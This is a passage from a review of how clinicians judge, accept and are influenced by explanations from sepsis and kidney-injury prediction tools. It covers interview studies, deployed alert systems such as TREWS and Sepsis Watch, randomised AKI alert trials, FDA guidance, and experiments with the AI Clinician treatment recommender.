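| Darla and colleagues | 57 surveyed, 11 interviewed | Survey questions and three pairs of mock alerts |

Prescribers are doctors and other staff who can order drugs. Only the CONCERN users had worked with explanations of their own patients' scores.

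The participants were not typical of hospital staff. Those in Toronto already knew about machine-learning tools, and everyone in the Pennsylvania study had less than ten years of inpatient experience. The CONCERN users were 31 years old on average, and none worked in intensive care. They also knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, so they may have held back criticism.

### Reasons, trends, evidence and a next step

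The Toronto clinicians all wanted to know which measurements had driven a prediction, because this would help them decide whether to order tests, return to the bedside or treat. They also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. Justifying a decision is different from checking the model, and a plausible explanation can help with it even if it misrepresents how the model made the prediction.

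CONCERN's dashboard shows how much each of five categories contributed to a patient's score. The categories include the content of nursing notes and how often nurses record vital signs. Many users wanted to see just the one value that had turned the patient's indicator yellow or red. Schwartz and colleagues note that many models' predictions can't be reduced to one value, and that it would be wrong to treat such a value as a cause. Showing one anyway would give these users what they asked for but misrepresent how the model reached its prediction.

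Usefulness and faithfulness can also conflict when a variable is important but nobody can act on it. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of age, which is not useful in an explanation if doctors would treat the patient the same way at any age. Leaving age out would save the doctor time but hide part of what the model used. Listing fixed characteristics separately might be a reasonable compromise.

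Clinicians in three of the studies asked for trends. In Pennsylvania, one nurse wanted to know how new an abnormality was, and complained about alerts that go off because a patient has just been for a walk. The clinicians who worked through the simulated sepsis cases in the 2024 study wanted to see how the risk score had changed. Intensive care clinicians in Toronto wanted to know which change in the patient had led to the prediction. A year later, Tonekaboni and others published FIT, a method designed to identify that change.

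Clinicians also asked for evidence about the model as a whole. Participants in the 2024 simulation wanted to know how developers had derived the score and how well it had performed in validation. One doctor who used CONCERN would not have trusted it on ordinary wards if its developers had trained it only on intensive-care patients. Others wanted published studies, or stories from colleagues who had caught a deteriorating patient early. Such stories are a poor guide because few people pass on the ones about false alarms. Saliency maps cannot supply this evidence. A short note on where researchers have tested the model and how often its alerts are right would come much closer to what these clinicians asked for.

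The fourth common request was for predictions to be linked to actions. The Pennsylvania clinicians found alerts without a clear next step unhelpful, and some prescribers wanted guidance on which antibiotic to choose. CONCERN doesn't recommend treatment. Some of its users wanted a rule that tied each score to an action, while others were satisfied with a reason to look at the chart again. A risk model can provide that reason, but a model that predicts sepsis hasn't learned which treatment would help, so any recommendation would need separate evidence.

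### Where the answers differ

Tonekaboni and colleagues report that clinicians wanted a certainty score with each prediction, but none of the 17 CONCERN users interviewed by Schwartz and colleagues asked for a measure of accuracy. Schwartz's team suggests this may be because their participants were talking about a real system. The interview questions may also explain the difference. Tonekaboni's team had prepared a question about whether knowing the model's confidence would change the clinician's reaction. When Schwartz's team raised the subject, CONCERN users said that an accuracy measure would help.

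CONCERN users mainly judged the system's accuracy by comparing its scores with their own impressions. Agreement increased their trust, and disagreement usually reduced it. An alert is most valuable when it contradicts a clinician who has missed something, but a clinician who judges alerts this way may dismiss it. Some users were less troubled by disagreement because they treated the score as one piece of information among many. For the same reason, some said they didn't need a detailed explanation.

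When Schwartz's team asked users how they would decide whether CONCERN was accurate, some said they would like to understand it better. But a clear explanation can accompany an inaccurate prediction, so if clinicians judge accuracy by how well they understand a model, a well-designed chart could lead them to trust it more than they should.

Nurses and prescribers often wanted different things. In Pennsylvania, prescribers asked for past antibiotics, culture results and signs of a weakened immune system, which affect the choice of treatment. Nurses were more interested in using an alert to raise their concerns with prescribers. Among the CONCERN users, only nurses worried about whether they were documenting "correctly" for the score. Some had changed their documentation, or said they would, to make the score match their own view of the patient. Explaining the score can encourage such changes,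 which could weaken the model because it was trained on notes that nurses had written for other purposes.

The Emory results show that people can understand "transparency" differently. All 57 survey respondents rated it important or very important, yet eight of the 11 interviewees preferred a mock alert that didn't mention AI. Some said they were tired of the term "AI". They seem to have wanted the reasons and evidence behind a recommendation more than a label identifying its source. This result is tentative because each pair of mock alerts differed in several ways and everyone saw the pairs in the same order. The alerts also recommended which intravenous fluid to give patients with infections, rather than predicting sepsis.

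Time pressure explains some of the other differences. The Toronto clinicians thought examples of similar patients could help with a diagnosis but did not find them appealing in intensive care or emergency work. Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals are also unhelpful when there is very little time to act. In contrast, *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with 15 German cardiovascular professionals, who valued counterfactuals because they suggested what action to take. These professionals were considering remote monitoring of patients with heart failure, where a doctor usually has longer to think.

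### Ratings of particular displays

Unlike most interview studies, Haas and colleagues showed each participant three explanations of the same prediction. Most preferred SHAP, whose chart they found intuitive. They considered Anchors, which gives a short rule that is enough to produce the prediction, too superficial. The article also describes two earlier panels, of ten and eleven clinicians, that favoured SHAP because they found it simple or easy to interpret. But clinicians can still misread a chart they find easy to read, for example when SHAP splits the credit for one cause between two variables.

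*Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* is a much larger study, in which 206 clinicians evaluated a force plot, a bar chart and a heatmap as ways to display SHAP values over time. The model used intensive-care time series to predict deterioration that might lead to intubation, so the displays resemble those for sepsis. Because all three use SHAP, the comparison can show which display clinicians prefer but not whether another explanation method would serve them better.

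There are few clinician ratings of sepsis explanations. The clearest example is the study described earlier, in which 15 nurses and 15 providers assessed SHAP values for an authorised sepsis tool. Almost all published judgements of attention maps come from the developers. Heart research has a similar gap. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals.

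For AKI, ratings by clinicians are almost entirely missing from the literature. Three studies come close:

- *Development and initial implementation of electronic clinical decision supports* surveyed 15 nursing staff, five physicians and three pharmacists about AKI alerts, drug warnings and a summary dashboard. Eighteen of the 23 (78%) said they would like to use the tools. They were rating the tools, not explanations of predictions.
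- *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020) asked 30 people to audit predictions of AKI for 12 patients with COVID-19. It tested whether several complementary explanations are more useful together. Auditing a model in a 45-minute questionnaire is closer to a developer's work than to a nurse's.
- *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019) scored saliency explanations for 100 patient records with AKI. An explanation counted as correct if its top-ranked input was a recent creatinine or urine value. This was a fair test because the model only had to detect AKI that already met the definition, but it did not involve clinicians' opinions.

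Developers of AKI models have almost no direct evidence of what kidney specialists or ward nurses think of the models' explanations. What clinicians want from sepsis explanations may not apply to AKI. After a sepsis alert, staff often need to recognise an infection and start treatment quickly, whereas after an AKI alert they may need to review drugs and fluids. For AKI, a list of the patient's kidney-damaging drugs could therefore be more useful than a trend in pulse.

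### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their predictions in ordinary sentences, which seems to meet clinicians' request for reasons they can use. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Postoperative Acute Kidney Injury* gives a language model a written description of an older surgical patient. The model goes through the patient's risk factors before making its prediction. The paper contrasts this with SHAP, which ranks the features but leaves doctors to work out why they matter.

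A rationale of this kind fills the gap that Ghassemi and colleagues identified, but the reason it gives may not be the actual reason for the prediction. A language model can explain from general medical knowledge why low blood pressure harms the kidneys, whether or not blood pressure affected its prediction. Doctors might also be less likely to question the explanation because it is fluently written.

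In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a conventional model to estimate risk in critical care and a language model to turn the estimate and its SHAP values into advice for the clinician. They tried this because risk models offer little guidance on managing an individual patient. Their feasibility study examined whether adding the risk model's output improves the language model's text. This design ties the text to a calculation, but any fault in the SHAP values carries over into the text, and the language model can add a causal story that SHAP doesn't support.

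*T-FIX* (2025) compares explanations from language models with criteria that experts would use. Its sepsis test has 100 cases, half of them positive, and the team checked the labels with a sepsis clinician. The criteria include a lactate of at least 2 mmol/l, low blood pressure, and antibiotics or blood cultures within the first two hours, which show that a clinician suspects a serious infection. An explanation can therefore earn credit for citing antibiotics that doctors have already ordered, a circularity also found in many sepsis labels.

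There is still little evidence of what clinicians think of such texts for sepsis and AKI alerts. Expert criteria measure how plausible a text is, so meeting them can't show whether a nurse would prefer a paragraph on the screen to a chart.

### Why a high rating shows less than it seems to

Many of the panels are very small. In one example from outside this field, *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* had five clinicians at one institution rate its SHAP explanations. The highest average rating, 4.60, was for how well the ranking fitted clinical experience. Given the reported spread, that average corresponds to three ratings of 5 and two of 4, and the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval would be about 3.9. The question measured plausibility rather than faithfulness, and the paper warns that the ratings are not evidence of clinical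 benefit.

Even the larger interview panels are small. At Emory, seven of 11 interviewees preferred a full explanation, with a link to the study behind it, to a short recommendation. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 35% to 85%, so most clinicians could still prefer the short recommendation.

Ratings are also hard to interpret without a comparison. In the survey of AKI tools, answers ranged from undecided to positive, and the undecided ones came mostly from people who weren't familiar with the tools. Perhaps the tools were good, but staff might have rated worse ones just as highly out of politeness. To find out, the researchers would have needed ratings of a second version of the tools, ideally one with no explanation.

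Some questions were also easy to say yes to. The Toronto interviewers asked whether clinicians would find it helpful to see the measurements that had most influenced the model, and whether this could save time. Few people are likely to say no to extra information that saves them time. At Emory, 35 of the 57 respondents had never used AI in clinical practice, so most were rating the importance of something they hadn't worked with. Of the respondents, 91% also considered it important that tools don't disrupt their work. Reading an explanation takes time, and the survey didn't measure how much they would give up for it.

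The clinicians also didn't have to act on their answers, for example by deciding whether to give antibiotics based on a chart they had praised. Ratings are a poor guide to behaviour, as the section on influence describes. The simulated sepsis cases give a small example of this. In their first analysis, the 12 clinicians worked from the clinical data and did not mention the risk score on the screen. They discussed it in later cases, after the interviewers had asked them about it, and then said they would like to know more about how it had been derived.

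## Acceptance: why hospital staff use or abandon sepsis and kidney alerts

Staff accept a system if they keep using it for their own patients. The number of alerts they answer is a poor measure of acceptance where they have to answer every one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed six users of Epic's sepsis module whose hospital had this requirement. All six ignored the module, although in a log of their responses they would have appeared to use it constantly.

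Six sepsis systems differ widely in the explanations they offer and in what researchers have measured:

| System | What users see as an explanation | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS | The patient's measurements, with stars on the most important | Interviews, responses to alerts, time to antibiotics, deaths |
| Sepsis Watch | None, only a colour for the level of risk | Interviews |
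| Epic's sepsis module | A percentage for each factor, buried in the interface | Interviews, accuracy |
| SepsisLab | Laboratory tests that would make the prediction more certain | Reactions to a prototype |
| COMPOSER | The leading features, shown with the alert | Treatment and deaths, before and after |
| Sepsis ImmunoScore | A score and one of four risk categories | Accuracy |

### TREWS: starred measurements and little time to read them

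The TREWS sepsis alert runs at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. It marks a patient with an icon in the clinician's patient list instead of interrupting with a pop-up. A doctor who clicks the icon sees the estimated risks of sepsis and death, the patient's treatment status, and the measurements the model used, with the most important ones starred. The doctor can then confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it.

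The developers chose the stars by replacing each value with the population average and checking how much the predicted risk changed. This is a form of occlusion, so it can miss a measurement that duplicates another.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed community hospital. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it checked measurements against fixed thresholds. They didn't think understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore the feature-importance display. The researchers had expected the lack of understanding to be a bigger barrier.

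The clinicians trusted TREWS mostly because they had watched it work on different kinds of patients, heard colleagues or a department head recommend it, and read about its validation. They also trusted it because they could ask the developers questions and request changes.

In one of those changes, made after early feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality team, the developers held back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so that staff could check the alert at the bedside. This matters a great deal for interpreting the interviews, because a doctor who can see that a patient is confused and breathing fast has less need to know why the model raised an alarm. The delay also shortens the advance warning that makes a predictive model useful.

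TREWS also replaced an unpopular alert, which fired whenever a patient had two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. One doctor complained that the old alert kept prompting for lactate tests even after doctors had ruled out sepsis. All 20 clinicians preferred TREWS, but they might have preferred any system that was more accurate than the old alert, with or without stars.

### Two years of responses

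Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, analysed every alert at the five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits:

| | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by TREWS | 31,591 | 6.7% of all visits |
| Evaluated by a doctor or other prescriber | 28,243 | 89% of those flagged |
| Evaluated within three hours | 22,982 | 73% of those flagged |
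| Confirmed as sepsis | 10,644 | 38% of those evaluated |

Staff were free to ignore the alerts, yet they responded to 89% of them, far more than the 6% to 45% the researchers cite for other systems. The 89% includes dismissed alerts, so it doesn't measure how often staff believed them.

The 38% is not a reliable measure of accuracy either. The researchers also applied a rule to the records afterwards to identify sepsis, and only 25% of the flagged patients met it. Staff confirmed 5,388 alerts for patients who met the rule, or 71% of the alerts they evaluated for that group. The other 5,256 confirmations, about half of the total, were for patients who did not meet it. Either the rule missed many real cases or staff accepted many false alerts, and there is no way to tell which from the data. The researchers also could not measure whether TREWS led doctors to prescribe too many antibiotics.

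Among patients with sepsis, a prompt response was most strongly associated with characteristics of the prescriber. Prescribers who worked in the emergency department, and those who had recently dealt with another TREWS alert, were each about 22% more likely to respond within three hours. Prescribers were less likely to respond when the unit had had many alerts the previous day. The link with recent use may mean that familiarity builds trust, but people who already like a system also use it more.

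The team then looked at 2,463 patients with sepsis who later had a substantial course of antibiotics. Staff had evaluated each patient's alert within three hours, and they dismissed 712 of the alerts (29%). They were more likely to dismiss an alert in the evening or at night, and when the patient lacked the key symptoms of sepsis. A warning could be most useful for patients without obvious symptoms, but the starred measurements evidently did not persuade these clinicians.

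Henry and colleagues suggest that showing the context of each alert, to avoid a "black box" presentation, may have improved adoption. They couldn't test this because all users had the same display. The suggestion also fits poorly with the interviews, where clinicians showed little interest in feature importance. Good accuracy, few interruptions and training at each hospital could explain the high response rate just as well.

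Prescribers who confirmed an alert within three hours ordered the first antibiotic 1.85 hours sooner than those who dismissed it or didn't respond in time. The objection to the lower mortality finding described earlier also applies to this association.

The developers of TREWS carried out both studies and have a financial interest in the system. Johns Hopkins has a licence agreement with Bayesian Health that entitles the university and two of the researchers, Katharine Henry and Suchi Saria, to a share of revenue. Saria founded the company, and both she and the university hold equity in it. An independent team has more reason to look for alerts that did harm, though the financial interest doesn't invalidate the results.

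### Sepsis Watch: nurses who pass on the warning

Sepsis Watch, a prediction system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, does not explain its predictions. Every hour, a neural network estimates whether a patient in the emergency department will meet the hospital's sepsis criteria within four hours. Each patient appears as a card coloured yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high, or black if the patient already meets the criteria. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watch the cards remotely, read the charts of patients with red or black cards, and phone the emergency doctor in charge.

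Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after the launch. The nurses were enthusiastic. They had seen the model predict sepsis correctly, and the project team had given them data on its success. The doctors were less enthusiastic. They knew of patients the model had missed or wrongly flagged, and every call interrupted their work.

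One doctor noticed that ordering a blood culture seemed to bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The doctor had apparently worked out what the model relied on without any explanation display, and understandably trusted it less.

Doctors sometimes asked the nurses why a patient who didn't look septic was at high risk. The nurses didn't know, but they could summarize the chart, for example by saying that the patient had come in with a cough and had already been given a lactate test and antibiotics. The summary shows the doctor that the nurse has done some work before calling. Doctors can also mistake it for an explanation of the prediction, although the nurse chose the facts without knowing which ones had influenced the model.

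Some nurses were uncomfortable calling about a patient whose record was still nearly empty, so they waited for more results and lost some of the time gained by the model's early warning. A list of reasons for the alert might have made them confident enough to call sooner, but a nearly empty record would have provided few reasons to list.

After the interviews, the team stopped requiring calls about patients whose doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. It also made the trend lines for the risk score less prominent, although clinicians in other studies have asked for trends.

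In Sandhu and colleagues' interviews about Sepsis Watch, even doctors who distrusted a prediction reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner. A system can therefore influence people who don't accept it. These accounts may be too favourable, because four of the 15 participants had helped to develop Sepsis Watch.

### Epic's module and the SepsisLab redesign

Zhang and colleagues interviewed five doctors and one nurse who worked in emergency, intensive or general medical care. The clinicians complained that Epic's alerts came late, were often wrong, lacked an explanation and did not help them decide what to do next. One emergency doctor estimated that relying on the module would put staff three to four hours behind. This fits the Michigan results for the module's first version, which did no better than chance before staff had begun to act, and adding an explanation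 can't make an alert useful if it arrives after treatment has started.

Epic's module included a percentage for how much each factor contributed to the score, but only one of the six knew about it. The percentages were not enough for this doctor, who said that a more accurate model wouldn't change anything because staff were already unsure how the current one worked and were looking for more explanation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that others might ignore the percentages even if Epic displayed them prominently, because its screens are already full of numbers.

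The team concluded that the module was trying to help with the wrong step. It gives a verdict on whether the patient has sepsis, which doctors see as their own job, when they would prefer help with deciding what to suspect and which tests to order. SepsisLab, the team's prototype, therefore predicts how a patient's risk will develop over the next four hours, shows how uncertain the prediction is, and recommends tests that would reduce the uncertainty. It chooses them as follows:

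1. Fill in the missing test results with plausible random values, many times over, and run the model each time.
2. Take the spread of the predictions (their standard deviation) as the uncertainty, U.
3. For each missing test i, try 500 possible results and average the uncertainty that remains, U(i).
4. Rank the tests by the expected reduction, U − U(i), and show the top five.

Suppose the predictions for a patient have a spread of 0.15. Knowing the lactate would reduce this to 0.09 on average, and knowing the white cell count would reduce it to 0.13. Lactate therefore ranks first, with a reduction of 0.06 against 0.02. The chart shows the sources of the model's uncertainty, not the reasons for a high risk. A doctor used to SHAP charts could easily misread a long bar for lactate as evidence of sepsis, even though nobody has measured the lactate yet.

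In a test on the Boston intensive-care records, the model had an AUROC of 0.79 with all laboratory results hidden, 0.90 with all of them available, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the program selected. But the program could reveal only results that doctors had ordered, so the experiment can't show what would happen if doctors ordered tests that they hadn't considered necessary.

Zhang and colleagues then showed the prototype to the same six clinicians, using records of five patients with sepsis and five without. All six liked the forecasts and test recommendations and wanted something similar in Epic. This is weak evidence of acceptance, because the team had built SepsisLab around these clinicians' complaints, each session lasted about half an hour, and nobody used the prototype for a real patient. One doctor was willing to order whatever tests the model needed, which is a little worrying,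 because a model that recommends tests to reduce its own uncertainty doesn't factor in their cost or discomfort.

### COMPOSER and the Sepsis ImmunoScore

COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego, sends its alerts to emergency department nurses along with the features that contributed most. It gives no prediction if a patient's data differ too much from its training data. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, used records of 6,217 patients with sepsis to compare outcomes before and after two emergency departments introduced it. The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower afterwards than expected (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), and the share of patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments was 5 points higher.

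Nurses can only have contributed to these improvements if they acted on some of the alerts. But the hospitals introduced the model, the listed features and a new routine for nurses together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Other changes in care over the same period could also have contributed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore in 2024. The score combines blood tests such as procalcitonin with other data from the record. A doctor who already suspects an infection has to request it, so it doesn't interrupt anyone and alert fatigue is less of a concern. For this tool, acceptance would mean that doctors keep ordering it and take the result into account.

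*An artificial intelligence (AI) tool achieved high diagnostic accuracy* (Cheng, 2026) summarises the newest evidence on accuracy, a study by Bhargava and colleagues of adults with suspected infection. The tool, probably the ImmunoScore, identified sepsis accurately on arrival and predicted how patients would fare. Accuracy gives doctors a good reason to use a test, but Epic's wide reach and poor reception show that staff may not rely on a tool just because their hospital has it.

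### Kidney alerts in randomised trials

Researchers have tested AKI alerts more rigorously than most sepsis alerts, by randomly assigning patients to have an alert or not. These alerts fire when a patient's creatinine has already risen enough to count as AKI, not when a risk model predicts it, so the reason is obvious and anyone can check it.

F. Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist, led three of the largest trials:

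| Trial | Patients | What the alert told clinicians | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 2015 | 2,393 | The patient has AKI | No benefit |
| Six hospitals in the Yale system, 2021 | 6,030 | The patient has AKI, with a link to suggested orders | AKI worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% with the alert and 20.9% without |
| Four hospitals in the Yale system, 2023 | 5,060 | The patient has AKI and is taking a drug that may be contributing | The same outcomes in 23.1% with the alert and 25.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance |

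At the two non-teaching hospitals in the 2021 trial, 15.6% of patients with the alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without it. The trial did not establish why. These hospitals contributed only 13% of the patients, and differences within subgroups are often due to chance, but an increase this large is a good reason not to assume that a clear and correct alert is harmless.

The alerts gave a clear reason for firing, but in the first two trials they didn't identify what had injured the kidneys, which a doctor needs to know to treat the patient. The 2023 alert came closer by naming a drug. Doctors stopped at least one of the drugs in question within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% of those without. Naming the drug may have caused this modest change, but the trial compared the alert with no alert, so a simpler message might have worked as well.

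### Does trust come from experience or from explanations?

Henry and colleagues argue that clinicians can come to trust a system without understanding its calculations. Trust develops mostly before and after an alert, through training, experience, colleagues' opinions and validation studies. Ghassemi and colleagues reach a similar position by criticizing the explanations themselves. On this view, developers who want doctors to use a system should focus on accuracy, timing and training.

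Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, made an accessible explanation one of the five design principles of SepsisLab. Sandhu and colleagues warn that clinicians trust a model less when its predictions can't be explained, particularly for patients who don't look ill. They still want clinicians to keep some scepticism, because it protects against overreliance.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems because the two systems gave alerts at different stages. TREWS alerted staff only once there were signs to see at the bedside, and its users felt little need for an explanation. Sepsis Watch warned about patients who still looked well, and doctors asked why. Clinicians may therefore care about a model's reasons mainly when they can't check its conclusion themselves. If so, the success of TREWS is a poor guide to what staff would need from a system that warns earlier.

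This interpretation remains untested because each study looked at one system with one display. TREWS and Epic's module differ in their accuracy, timing, interruptions and training as well as in their explanations, so nobody can attribute the difference in acceptance to the stars. The interviews record what staff believe influenced them and the logs record which alerts they answered, but neither shows what the same staff would have done without the explanation.

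To find out, a hospital could run a trial modeled on the AKI trials, randomly assigning wards to receive the same sepsis alert with or without the leading features. It could record how often staff open the explanation and respond to alerts, both at first and a year later. Assigning individual patients would be easier, but a nurse who sees explanations for some patients may learn how the model works and apply that knowledge to the others.

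### What the FDA asks developers to show

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, explains the four criteria software must meet to qualify for the exemption. The fourth comes closest to requiring explanations, because developers must intend the software to let clinicians independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

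To meet this criterion, according to Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the agency recommends that developers provide:

- the purpose of the software and its intended users;
- the medical information that it needs as input;
- a plain-language description of how they built and validated it, including the data and the results;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown.

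Only the last item on the list has to change from patient to patient, and none of the items requires saliency maps or SHAP values. The agency also advises developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader. Much of the list is the kind of evidence TREWS users said they valued, such as which patients the developers used to build and test the model.

A sepsis alert can't qualify for the exemption, however good its explanation. According to Faruq and Deoras, software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm is a regulated device, because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports a time-critical decision. The agency reasons that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, since they don't have time to consider other information. The TREWS interviews support the point about time, and an explanation is a weak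 safeguard if staff don't have time to read it.

The criteria determine which software the FDA regulates as a device. They don't specify what explanation a regulated sepsis alert should display.

The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor in May 2026. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that the monitor had also qualified for an extra payment from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The payment gives hospitals a financial reason to install the monitor, whatever their staff think of its explanations. When it announced the clearance, the company called the monitor the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to be cleared and cited the TREWS studies as evidence. It presented the 89% response rate as "high provider adoption", without mentioning that the figure includes dismissed alerts.

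The rules are less clear for AKI. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated time-critical software as failing the third criterion, while the new guidance considers urgency under the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. In one of the agency's examples, software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion, while a similar prediction without that deadline can pass. By this standard, DeepAKI, which predicts AKI within 24 hours, would probably count as time-critical. A model that gives several days' warning might not, and its developers would then have a stronger incentive to show clinicians the basis for its predictions.

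## Influence: do explanations change treatment decisions

An AI system influences clinicians when seeing its output changes what they do. An explanation has its own influence only if adding it to the same output changes the decision further. Most of the relevant sepsis experiments concern advice on fluid and vasopressor doses for patients who already have sepsis, not alerts that a patient may be developing it.

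A common measure of influence is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final decision − initial decision) ÷ (advice − initial decision)

Suppose a doctor plans to give a patient 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 200 ml, and the doctor settles on 130 ml. The weight of advice is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. If other doctors see the same advice with a SHAP chart and average 0.4, the chart has added 0.1.

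The formula is undefined when the doctor's first answer equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. It also doesn't measure whether the final dose was better. A doctor who moves halfway towards a harmful dose scores 0.5, the same as one who moves halfway towards a good dose.

Findings about treatment advice apply only partly to risk alerts. Advice specifies a dose, so researchers can measure how far a doctor moved towards it, while an alert gives a probability without specifying a treatment. The doctors in these experiments also had only one patient's data to consider. In practice, a doctor who receives an alert is busy with other patients and may not have thought of sepsis, so the alert could affect treatment far more than a suggested dose would, or not at all.

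Doctors' reactions to the explanations should carry over better to alerts, which use the same kinds of display. Treatment advice may even be a favourable test of explanations, because clinicians seem to care most about a model's reasons when they can't check its conclusion. Nobody can check at the bedside whether 200 ml an hour was the best dose.

### The AI Clinician

Two of the experiments used versions of the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. The original learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients with sepsis in the Boston database. It uses reinforcement learning, which looks for the series of actions that leads to the best eventual outcome:

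1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, and sort every block into one of 750 groups of similar patients, called states.
2. Divide the possible treatments into 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor.
3. Estimate the value of each action in each state from what happened to past patients, with a reward for survival and a penalty for death.
4. Recommend the action with the highest value.

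The calculation in step 3 is

Value of action a in state s = Σ P(s′) × [reward + γ × value of s′]

P(s′) is the share of past patients who moved to state s′ after receiving action a in state s, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later outcomes.

The records only partly show why doctors chose each treatment, so a treatment can look good because doctors gave it to patients who would have recovered anyway. Nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient. The experiments with the AI Clinician could therefore measure whether doctors moved towards its advice, but not whether they were right to do so.

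### An explanation that added nothing measurable

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, recruited 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience. On a computer, each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients, the first four of them for practice. For the other 12, each doctor worked with all four versions of the display:

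- **Baseline:** the patient's data only.
- **Peers:** the data and the range of doses that doctors in Boston had given to patients in the same state.
- **AI:** the data and the AI Clinician's suggested doses, as text.
- **Explained AI:** the data, the suggested doses and the five features that contributed most to the patient's state.

Different doctors saw the same patient with different displays, so the team could compare the doses they prescribed. Nobody had to give an initial answer. This avoids tying doctors to a first guess, but it means that the study measured a shift between groups and not a weight of advice for each doctor. These are the average shifts from the baseline:

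| Display | Fluid (ml/h) | p-value | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Explained AI | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions, but adding an explanation had no further measurable effect on them. Doctors spent about as long on each patient with the explanation (83 seconds) as with the advice alone (79 seconds).

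The shifts ignore direction, so a 50 ml/h change counts the same whether the dose rose or fell. Two groups of doctors would differ somewhat even if they saw the same display, so part of every figure is ordinary disagreement. That part may be large, because the 70 ml/h shift with the peer display was far from statistically significant. The similar shifts of 85 and 90 ml/h don't rule out a modest effect of the explanation. If the reported standard deviations (60 and 83 ml/h) describe variation among the study's 24 patients, the difference between these two shifts is uncertain by about 40 ml/h in either direction.

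Prescriptions also varied more between doctors when the dose suggested on the display was higher than they would have given unaided, and varied less when it was lower. The decrease may be partly because doses can't fall below zero.

The explanation was weak. The AI Clinician assigns patients to the state whose average values are closest to theirs, and the display listed the five features on which the patient was closest to those averages. If the average sodium in a state is 139 and the patient's is also 139, sodium can top the list, although a normal sodium is no reason for a particular dose. The list shows how typical the patient is of the group, but not why the group should receive 200 ml an hour. Several doctors said the features didn't seem physiologically plausible.

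Doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and senior doctors rated it at 2.0. Neither these ratings nor the doctors' enthusiasm for AI correlated with how closely they followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. This is a serious problem for the interviews and rating panels described earlier, which rely on self-reports.

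The correlation is still an indirect test, because a doctor who follows explained advice closely may be responding to the advice rather than the explanation. A direct test would compare each doctor's rating with how much the explanation changed that doctor's prescriptions beyond the effect of the advice alone. With 12 patients spread over four displays, the study had too few decisions per doctor to estimate this well.

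Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may already have persuaded every doctor who could be persuaded, or that the explanation may have been too basic to persuade anyone. Doctors may also have quickly formed a habit of either using or skipping the explanations. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Better ratings without more agreement

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients on screen. The team had rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer Boston records and deliberately chose patients for whom its advice differed from common practice. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to increase, decrease or leave unchanged the fluids and the vasopressors. They saw a different display for each patient, always in this order:

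1. No AI.
2. The recommended doses as text.
3. The text and a SHAP chart of five features.
4. The text and a chart of five possible treatments, with the AI's score for each and how often past clinicians had chosen it.

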